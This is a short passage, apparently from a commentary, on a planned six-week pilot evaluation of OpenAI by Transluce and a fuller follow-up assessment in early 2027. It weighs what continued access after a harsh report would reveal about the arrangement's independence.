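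A smaller test could come sooner, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader access. If Transluce's first report is harsh and OpenAI still grants that access, the arrangement will have continued despite an unwelcome finding. We will learn much less from the follow-up if the report is mild.
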